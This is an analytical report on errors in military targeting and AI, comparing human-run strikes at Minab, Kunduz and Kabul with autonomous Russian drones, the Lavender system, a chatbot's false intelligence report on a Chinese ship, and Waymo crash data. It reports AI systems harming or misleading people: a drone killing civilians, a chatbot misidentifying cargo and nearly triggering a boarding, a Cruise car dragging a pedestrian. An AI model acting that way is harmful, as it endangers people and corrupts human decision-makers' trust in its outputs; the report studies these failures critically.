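As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its findings, though officials had said for months that the report was nearly complete. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained provisions to force its release.

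Until then, the evidence about Maven comes mainly from anonymous officials and a company with a commercial interest in denying fault. The evidence about the outdated entry is much stronger, because satellite images and the school's website confirm that the site had changed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. UN investigators said in September that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

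### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft with side-mounted guns, fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Staff at an American headquarters had the right information but failed to use it, whereas the people who approved the strike at Minab had the wrong information. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military's investigation that November.

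The crew meant to attack a nearby government building that Taliban fighters had captured. They had taken off in a hurry to help troops on the ground, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. The aircraft then moved away from its planned position to avoid a possible missile, which made its aiming system less accurate. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the system pointed to an empty field, so they looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had received and found the hospital.

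When the gunship returned to its original position, its aiming system pointed to the correct building. The crew overruled the system and kept the hospital as their target, although they saw no hostile activity there.

The crew's headquarters had a last chance to prevent the attack a minute before it began, when the crew radioed in the hospital's coordinates. The same location was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there noticed the match. A fault on the aircraft had disabled its video and electronic messages, so the headquarters couldn't see what the crew were looking at.

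The firing lasted about 29 minutes. Twelve minutes after it started, Médecins Sans Frontières told an American officer that its hospital was under attack. The headquarters and the commander on the ground took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. More than half of the attack took place after the warning, even though people controlled every shot and had a working radio. In its final report, released in April 2016, the military blamed human errors made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. It disciplined 16 people but did not bring criminal charges.

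### The white car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a US drone crew followed a Toyota Corolla through the city for about eight hours. They believed its driver was preparing another bombing for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he loaded into the car held water. The drone's missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

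Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. Mahshie (2021) reports in *'Confirmation Bias' Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* that Said cited confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. American intelligence had warned of a white Corolla, and once the team had settled on the one it later struck, it mistook ordinary stops and packages for preparations for an attack. Said also found errors in execution and breakdowns in communication.

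The video showed a child near the car about two minutes before the launch, but according to Said, this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended better information-sharing during operations and new measures against confirmation bias. Schifrin and Rogin report in *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that the Pentagon agreed to change its procedures but disciplined nobody.

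The base rate helps explain why the team grew more confident over eight hours of watching but was still wrong. White Corollas are very common in Kabul. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the city has 10,000 of them and one carries a bomb, and that 90% of bombers' cars but only 1% of innocent ones would make a day of suspicious-looking stops and be loaded in a suspicious-looking way. About 100 innocent cars would still fit the pattern, so a car that fitted it would have less than a 1% chance of carrying the bomb. The real team had other evidence, including a building it linked to the Islamic State, but the car's behaviour was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

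*Operational Errors and Civilian Casualties* (2025), an article on the Afghan war, criticises US reliance on this kind of "pattern-based targeting". The article discusses it as a human practice, but an autonomous weapon that attacks whatever matches a target profile would select targets in much the same way.

### What a machine would have changed

Stale data, confirmation bias, poor communication and haste contributed to these strikes. Whether a machine would have avoided these errors is a separate question for software that checks people's decisions and for a weapon that makes its own. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) note that the debate has mostly concerned how to stop AI from being indiscriminate, and they ask instead how it could protect civilians.

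An autonomous weapon would have repeated the error at Minab if given the same database entry. A Tomahawk already flies to its coordinates without a pilot, and removing the people who approved the launch would not have changed those coordinates. A weapon with a camera might have detected that the site had changed, but it would also have had to recognise a school and abort the strike. An analyst had already noticed the change, but the finding never reached the target list. Software that routinely compared satellite images could have detected the change years before the strike, but it would have prevented the error only if its warning had blocked the strike until somebody checked the site.

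It is less clear whether a machine would have avoided confirmation bias. A program that examines each picture separately does not become more attached to its first conclusion, as the Kabul team did over eight hours. It might have labelled the child correctly and alerted the crew. But if its users had set it to find a white Corolla that made certain stops, the search would have had their expectation built into it. The program could then have found many harmless cars that matched, whereas the human team could follow only a few, and a weapon that attacked every match would have repeated the error each time.

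The Kunduz strike offers the best case for automation, because a computer can easily compare coordinates with a list of protected places. An interlock on the gunship could have blocked fire at a listed hospital without selecting targets itself. It would have needed to work without a data link, since the aircraft's had failed, and to block all fire if nobody had loaded the list, since the crew left without theirs. An autonomous gunship without such an interlock might have returned to the correct building when its aiming system recovered, or it might have kept attacking the hospital because it matched the description of the target.

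Haste had a different cause in each case. The Kunduz crew left early to help troops under fire, and the Kabul team feared an imminent bombing. At Minab, software helped make the haste possible. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut the time staff spent on target lists from hours to several minutes. The same software could have made the strike less likely if people had used the saved time to check old entries.

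Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 listed targets are out of date. Reviewers with an hour for each target catch 90% of the outdated entries, which leaves two. Reviewers with a few minutes for each catch half, which leaves ten. If faster planning also lets the force attack 3,000 targets with the same share of outdated entries, the quick review misses 30 of 60. Wrongful strikes have then risen from two to 30 without any recognition error by the software.

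A rule against strikes based on unverified entries would prevent many of these errors, whether a person or a machine chose the target. Commanders would want a way to override it, because an old entry may describe a missile site that is about to fire. In the Minab case, commanders were already able to set aside alerts, and did so on the first day of the war.

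## Field reports of weapons and software that select targets

People chose the targets at Minab, Kunduz and Kabul. In Ukraine, some drones now select targets themselves. In Gaza and during the Iran war, people acted on the output of software. Almost everything known about these cases comes from journalists, officials and companies, because armed forces have published very little about how such systems perform in use.

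### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small, mass-produced Russian drone with fixed wings, dived towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front line. It hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing two men aged 41 and 48 and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run.

The *New York Times* investigated the attack, and Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* retells its findings in detail. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and its onboard software chose which object to hit. Ukrainian officers and drone experts believe the software chose propane tanks because its developers had trained it to recognise and attack them.

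The evidence for this comes from wreckage and from the way the drones flew. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. So a remote pilot could not have watched the video and picked out the tanks.

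A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, since it could have been following a programmed route. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The module held pictures of the terrain, which a drone on a fixed route could compare with its camera view to stay on course. That comparison needs computing power, so Antena 3 is not quite right that such a drone wouldn't need the module.

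The strongest evidence is the module's code, which Ukrainian officials say was not encrypted, so they could read which kinds of object the software was meant to attack. If they read it correctly, the software did more than navigate.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two unexploded drones, which came from earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. The reporters photographed the minicomputers, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza notes that the reporters' article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Accounts also differ on which drone's module the officials read. Meduza and Antena 3 link it to the fatal attack, while The Insider writes of minicomputers from other Russian drones.

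The conclusion about the fatal drone may therefore depend partly on its resemblance to the others. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that if the findings hold, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

### What went wrong in Zaporizhzhia

Nothing published so far shows that the drone misidentified anything. It never reached the tanks, so nobody can tell whether it had recognised them correctly or would have hit them. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said its developers had trained it in virtual reality. Such training raises the risk of error when the real scene looks different.

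The drone did fail to navigate around a building near the gas station, according to The Insider. The software may have misjudged the building's wall, a part may have malfunctioned, or the aircraft may have been unable to turn tightly enough. Whatever the cause, this failure of precision meant that the drone killed people near the wall instead of people near the tanks.

Humans chose the drone's destination. Local air-defence officials told the newspaper that Russia's targets in its tests in the city had been fuel pumps and propane tanks at gas stations, as well as military recruitment centres. They did not know why Russia had picked these targets. Better recognition and navigation would not have protected civilians, because a drone that worked perfectly would have flown into the propane tanks of a gas station, where the explosion might have killed more than three people.

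A remote pilot might have cleared the wall, or seen the people and turned away. But there is no reason to assume that a pilot would have spared the three victims, since Russian air attacks have killed thousands of Ukrainian civilians, mostly with weapons that people aimed or programmed. The drone was built without an antenna, however, so nobody could call it off after launch.

Antena 3 also reports that some experts want future weapons to be required to carry such software, because a weapon that can examine its target before impact may be safer than a bomb or shell that can't. This is plausible for a drone that aborts its attack when it detects a crowd. But its developers would have to train it to detect people and program it to turn away, and the published descriptions of the Russian code mention only things to attack.

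### Ukraine's own tests

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in late July that Ukraine had recently tested a similar weapon, a fully autonomous drone system, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said the drones had targeted fuel depots and military equipment and had killed no civilians.

Almost nobody can check this, because Russia controls Crimea and independent investigators can't easily visit the sites. Russian officials can, and they would have good reason to publicise a civilian death. Meduza found no reports of any deaths from these attacks, which slightly supports Fedorov. But Russian officials might not know that a drone had selected its own target unless they recovered its computer. Ukraine may not know all the results either. If its drones carried no radio link, it would have to learn what they hit from other aircraft, satellites or people on the ground.

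Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej, describes a report of 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones. The drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, they had no communications link and used onboard software to find and attack targets.

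If the drones lost their link in flight and went on to pick new targets, this would be a real example of the setting Scharre calls fail-deadly. The commentary does not explain whether enemy jamming cut the link or the Ukrainians had planned to do without it. It cites no independent confirmation.

A developer also has commercial reasons to report success, and dead soldiers are evidence only of the attacks that worked. The claim leaves out how many targets the drones missed and whether they attacked anything they shouldn't have. Even if all ten had attacked correctly, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, by the same calculation that testers use for missiles.

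Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker who blamed the Minab strike on bad coordinates, gave Military Times a less favorable figure in spring 2026: "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets, not more." He attributed this to camouflage. His company, Aero Center, sells semi-autonomous drones, so he gains nothing from understating what they can do. However, he gave no test results, and "less than half" could mean 45% or 10%.

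He said that an operator always commands the strike itself "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". That danger comes from false positives, whereas his figure describes false negatives.

Matviyuk wants drones to depend less and less on their operators, and he thinks automatic targeting works well in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Using it there would solve the problem of misses, but it would reduce the danger to civilians only if few of them were nearby, because civilian vehicles on open roads, such as buses, are not camouflaged either.

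Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to an operator. Within a few months, Kokhanovskyy and Fedorov were describing attacks without an operator. The companies may have spoken only for their own products, or practice may have changed quickly. Both sides in the war have a strong motive to make that change, because drone pilots have become prime targets and a drone that needs no pilot during its attack keeps them out of danger.

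### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender, a disputed software system that proposed people to attack, had marked men in Gaza as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the allegation that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

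Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Such a check catches women whom the software has marked by mistake, but not men who aren't militants. The officers also said that the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants. Up to 100 of every 1,000 people on such a list would be there wrongly, and most of them would pass the check.

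The Israeli military rejected this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. But officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on a name despite those rules. The military disputed what the officers said the software was for, but gave no figures of its own for errors or review times.

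Later evidence is more about the war's results than the software. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and *+972* reported on a classified Israeli database that, as of that May, listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so the listed fighters made up 17% of the total. The Israeli military said the published figures were incorrect.

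Even if the figures are right, they don't measure Lavender's errors, because the other 83% of the dead include people killed beside a correctly identified fighter, fighters whom nobody had named, and people killed in attacks in which Lavender played no part. The figures suggest that very large numbers of civilians died, but they don't show how many were mistaken for fighters and how many were bystanders whose deaths the attackers accepted.

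The 10% also lacks a human error rate for comparison. Lavender would have halved the error rate if Israeli analysts working without it had been wrong about 20% of the people they named, but made it five times as high if they had been wrong about 2%. In either case, the software could have increased the number of wrongful attacks if it let analysts name many more people.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The case shows how a machine's error can get past several people who could have stopped it, although no autonomous weapon was involved.

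Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* relays the sequence of events. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot's answer, which combined public information with secret intercepts, was that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

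Officers who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence. Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had prepared to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air.

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that officials did not examine the analyst's report more closely until shortly before the planned boarding. They found that the analyst had used AI to prepare it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

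People caught the error by going back to the intelligence behind the report. As Keating notes, CNN's account does not name them or explain what made them look again. The reason matters because a mandatory check would probably catch the next false report too, while one officer's hunch might not. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

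It is hard to divide the blame between the analyst and the chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while the other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. According to CNN's evidence, the chatbot misjudged the cargo and the analyst passed on its answer without checking it properly. The second use of AI made things worse because it made an unverified answer look like a finished product.

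Keating contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov knew the alarm came from a computer, whereas the people preparing to board the ship apparently did not know that a chatbot had helped identify its cargo, so they had less reason to doubt the identification.

Intelligence officers have made the same mistake without AI. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a weeks-long standoff, Saudi inspectors and American advisers searched the ship and found none. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford University, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers, who didn't question where their information came from. She thinks AI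 makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source.

Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine* cites a source who said this was not the only such error in American intelligence. The pace of work may add to the problem. Several sources told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. Agencies use different tools under different rules, with no common standard for checking the results. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, one person familiar with military policy complained that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or fratricide.

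An operation at sea leaves hours to check again, and a boarding party can inspect the cargo before anyone sinks the ship. The main danger was that the Chinese crew or government would respond with force. If a commander had instead given the ship's position to a weapon that attacks without further approval, there would have been less time to discover the mistake, and the weapon might have sunk the ship before anyone inspected the cargo.

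### Why the reports give no error rates

None of these accounts includes the number of decisions needed to calculate an error rate. Russia began testing autonomous Molniya drones in May, but it has not published how many it has launched. Three deaths at Zaporizhzhia would mean one for every 20 launches if it had sent 60 drones there, or one for every 200 if it had sent 600. In the case of the Chinese ship, the missing number is how many reports chatbots helped to write. One false report in ten would be alarming, but one in 100,000 might be better than analysts manage alone.

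A death toll per launch would still not be an error rate, because it would combine the weapon's mistakes with its users' intentions.

Most of the sources also have an interest in what people believe. Ukrainian officials want the world to be alarmed by Russian weapons and reassured about Ukraine's own. Developers want to sell drones, and the Israeli military has a reputation to defend. CNN's sources on the ship are anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives. An interest doesn't make a claim false, but a claim is more credible when the source has no clear reason to make it. Nvidia had no obvious reason to confirm that its product was in a Russian weapon, so its confirmation is among the more reliable facts in the record.

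It is also often unclear which decisions a machine made. Some of Russia's tests with another drone, the V2U, used AI only for the "last mile", the final approach to a target that an operator had already chosen. A count that included those flights would credit or blame the software for human choices. Bondar says the Russian technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation, according to the summary of her analysis in Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*. It is even less certain whether Lavender belongs in such a count, because the two sides disagree about whether it selected anyone at all.

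Official inquiries could fill some of these gaps. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to examine the ship incident and the Minab strike with unrestricted access. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures.

On 29 October the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing on the use of AI in military operations. Their questions cover the rules for keeping documents, according to *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026). Those rules matter because investigators can calculate a chatbot's error rate only if agencies keep analysts' questions and the chatbot's answers.

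Autonomous drones are harder to study. A single-use drone usually destroys its records when it explodes, and without a radio link it can't transmit them first. The best-preserved evidence comes from drones that failed to explode, so it over-represents malfunctions, and the side that was under attack ends up with it.

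## The comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers

Nobody can calculate an error rate for autonomous weapons from the field reports, because the reports leave out how many decisions the weapons made. Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because both do the same task on the same streets, companies and governments estimate how many miles each group drives, and police, regulators and insurers record the harm. Like a targeting system, the software in these cars has to recognise people and vehicles through sensors, predict their movements and act within seconds.

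### Crash rates per mile

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The main independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

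For most of this period, companies had to report any contact involving their automated cars, even a scrape, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the reports on 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered 50 million miles.

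Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a ratio of 0.32, so Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often. The table gives this ratio for several kinds of crash. Where the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference in crash rates.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
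|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Ran into the car ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's own figures cover more miles and show larger reductions. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (about three instead of 58). It puts the reduction in injury crashes with cyclists at 86%. The IIHS study had too few of these crashes to support a conclusion.

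*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than among human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common than among human drivers.

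Insurance claims give a separate measure of harm. Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles, and Waymo reports 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo's account, as quoted by the website Human Progress, says its cars had two injury claims where human drivers would have had 26. If the 26 is exact, two claims are compatible with a true reduction of about 72% to 99%.

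Deaths are too rare to compare yet, as Waymo itself says. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. A later death shows how hard such cases are to interpret. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another driver hit them and fled.

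### How self-driving cars crash

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same industry. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, sorts crashes in California in 2023 into four categories:

- **Possible false detections (about 50%):** the car brakes hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist, and the driver behind runs into it.
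- **Unexpected actions by others (33%):** another road user does something unusual and the car responds badly.
- **Missed detections (10%):** the car fails to perceive something, such as a pole, a gate or a flooded road.
- **Planning mistakes (7%):** the car perceives the scene correctly but chooses a bad path, for example around a bicycle.

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes. They discovered the other problems after putting the cars on public roads.

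Her main example of an unexpected event is an accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street at night and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from General Motors' Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked hard but struck her, and she fell underneath. It then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the curb. She spent almost a year in hospital.

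The car had no sensors underneath it, but its accelerometers registered a collision just after its camera detected the pedestrian. Cummings also writes that the car had predicted the collision at least seven seconds in advance, yet sped up as it approached. She thinks a human driver would be unlikely to drag a pedestrian this way. A driver who had seen someone disappear under the car and felt the impact would normally stop and look.

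Once the sensors lost sight of the woman, the car no longer treated her as being there. Cummings attributes this error to computer-vision software having no memory. That explanation is too broad, because software that predicts a collision seven seconds ahead must follow movement over time. A drone could make the same kind of error if it saw a family enter a building and treated the building as empty once they were out of sight.

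Cruise stopped its driverless service that month. Every car in its fleet might have responded to the same situation in the same way, whereas nobody would take all human drivers off the road because one of them dragged a pedestrian.

### Shares and rates

Cummings infers her largest category from rear-end crashes. She notes that other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind in 50% of their crashes, compared with about 30% for human drivers, and suspects that the cars were braking unnecessarily. But the share could also be higher because self-driving cars have fewer crashes of other types.

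In the IIHS figures, two-vehicle collisions in which the car was hit from behind make up about 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's rate of such crashes per mile is still 40% lower than human drivers', although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Their share is higher for Waymo because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds. For instance, they hardly ever run into the car ahead.

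Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tested the explanation more directly with federal reports from all the operators. If self-driving cars often stopped without reason, they should be stationary unusually often when another car hits them from behind. But they were stationary in 52% of the more serious rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This doesn't rule out false braking, because a car that is braking hard may still be moving when another car hits it.

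False braking, in which a car brakes when it shouldn't, could still be a problem within a good overall record. In Waymo's own data, injury crashes between vehicles travelling one behind the other are only 48% below the human benchmark, the smallest statistically significant reduction for any crash type. Careless drivers, whom no software can control, must partly explain why the reduction is smaller, and false braking may also contribute.

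A lower crash rate can also hide a new kind of failure. Waymo recalled the software in all its cars because the cars kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Nobody was hurt, so these incidents added nothing to the injury rate. A safety assessor therefore needs the total rate to judge how much harm the system does now, and a breakdown by type of failure to judge what might happen when conditions change.

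### What the figures compare

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this benchmark doesn't make a system "safe", and that comparing machines with how people actually drive differs from comparing them with how well people could drive. In other research, Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

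Some critics quoted by Infobae say that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The insurance study weakens this objection. Waymo (2024) reports that its cars had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than cars built between 2018 and 2021, many of which have emergency braking. Waymo also estimates that emergency braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so by itself it could explain a reduction of only about 12%.

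The benchmark also depends on which area researchers include and how they adjust the crash data. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injuries and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS makes neither adjustment and includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below the IIHS figure. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its count includes injuries too slight for most people to report.

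Both comparisons leave out freeways and cover cities with little snow. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow roads make severe crashes less likely, but crowded city streets produce more collisions per mile, so it isn't clear whether this difference favours Waymo or human drivers.

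Cummings considers every claim that AI drives better than people to be false, because every company has people who assist its cars remotely. Some interpret confusing scenes for the car, and others may take over the controls. Waymo replies that its staff only give the car extra information in unusual situations and that outside auditors have examined the arrangement.

Cummings is right that the published rates describe cars with human help. But a remote assistant who responds to a car's requests for help would usually be too slow to prevent a collision at an intersection, where the improvement over human drivers is greatest. The help probably matters more when a car can stop and wait for a response. A drone in flight often can't wait, and the Russian drones found in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for requesting help.

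The injury figures for self-driving cars are also lower because some of the cars are empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when he counted only occupied cars. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated.

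Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for comparisons with human drivers, so these comparisons don't cover its competitors. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, but outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from that number. Researchers can check Waymo's crashes against the reports that federal law requires, but they have to rely on the company's own mileage figures. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases and minor incidents.

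The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes, and their wording can influence readers. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other, instructing it to ignore blame. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched this in only seven. A military that relied on its drone units' own summaries of wrongful attacks could be misled in the same way.

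IIHS president David Harkey concludes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The studies support that conclusion, since they all find an advantage for Waymo, though they differ on its size.

### From streets to battlefields

Waymo's record shows that machines can outperform people at a dangerous task in public, but it is much weaker evidence that autonomous weapons will outperform human operators.

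Other drivers in San Francisco are not trying to make self-driving cars fail. If a third of the crashes in Cummings's data came from unexpected behaviour in ordinary traffic, an enemy who deliberately behaves unexpectedly should cause autonomous weapons to make many more errors.

Self-driving cars also get far more use than autonomous weapons. Waymo's cars have driven millions of miles a week in the same few cities, so its engineers can correct a fault and soon see whether the correction worked. A single-use drone makes one attack, perhaps in a place where no similar drone has flown. Ruling out rare failures takes thousands of trials without a failure, and no force will make enough attacks under stable conditions to match Waymo's sample.

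After a car crash, investigators usually know what was hit and who was hurt. In war, the two sides may disagree about whether a dead man was a fighter, as they do in Gaza, and investigators may be unable to reach the site. Cummings points out that armed forces also keep their failures secret. American law, by contrast, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars.

The most common suspected error in Cummings's data, false detection, would also be much deadlier in a weapon than in a car. A car that detects a nonexistent obstacle brakes, which is dangerous but often does no harm, whereas a weapon would attack the supposed target unless its designers had made it hold fire whenever a detection was uncertain.

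The weapons most like Waymo's cars are defensive ones that work in a known area, with a crew that can be consulted and plenty of recorded data. Even with these weapons, the *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* accidents show how much a ship's situation can differ from what its crew expects.

### Testing instead of a ban

Cummings places AI-enabled weapons in the highest category of risk but opposes a general ban. She argues that the same AI can serve in a weapon, a household device or an airliner's route planner, and that countries may refuse to join a treaty, as some have refused to join the Ottawa Convention against landmines. She wants governments to build physical test ranges, agree on specific test procedures through bodies such as the UN and NATO, and have people certify weapons before use. She thinks much of the human control has to come during testing and certification because weapons can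 act too fast for people to supervise.

Her objection to a ban doesn't seem to cover every kind of AI. She calls generative models, which produce text, images or plans, highly unsuitable for weapons, and in 2025 she published *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*. Some of her evidence comes from tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and those tests are weak evidence of how well current models reason about space.

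The argument from shared technology is weak because a treaty can prohibit a use without prohibiting the technology behind it, as the ban on chemical weapons does. Major powers would probably refuse to join, which is a better reason to invest in testing, though governments could test weapons and negotiate limits on them at the same time.

Her case for physical tests is stronger, because simulations include only the problems their designers have thought of. By her figures, 83% of the California crashes fell into categories that developers hadn't anticipated before they put the cars among ordinary road users. A test range with dummy vehicles and actors would reveal some of the equivalent failures in weapons, but others would probably appear only in combat.

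## Legal and ethical standards for judging the comparison

Tests can measure how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable. The law of armed conflict restricts every attack but sets no maximum error rate for people or machines. Advocates and critics of autonomous weapons therefore apply their own standards, and the same weapon can meet some of them and fail others.

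### Three duties that bind people

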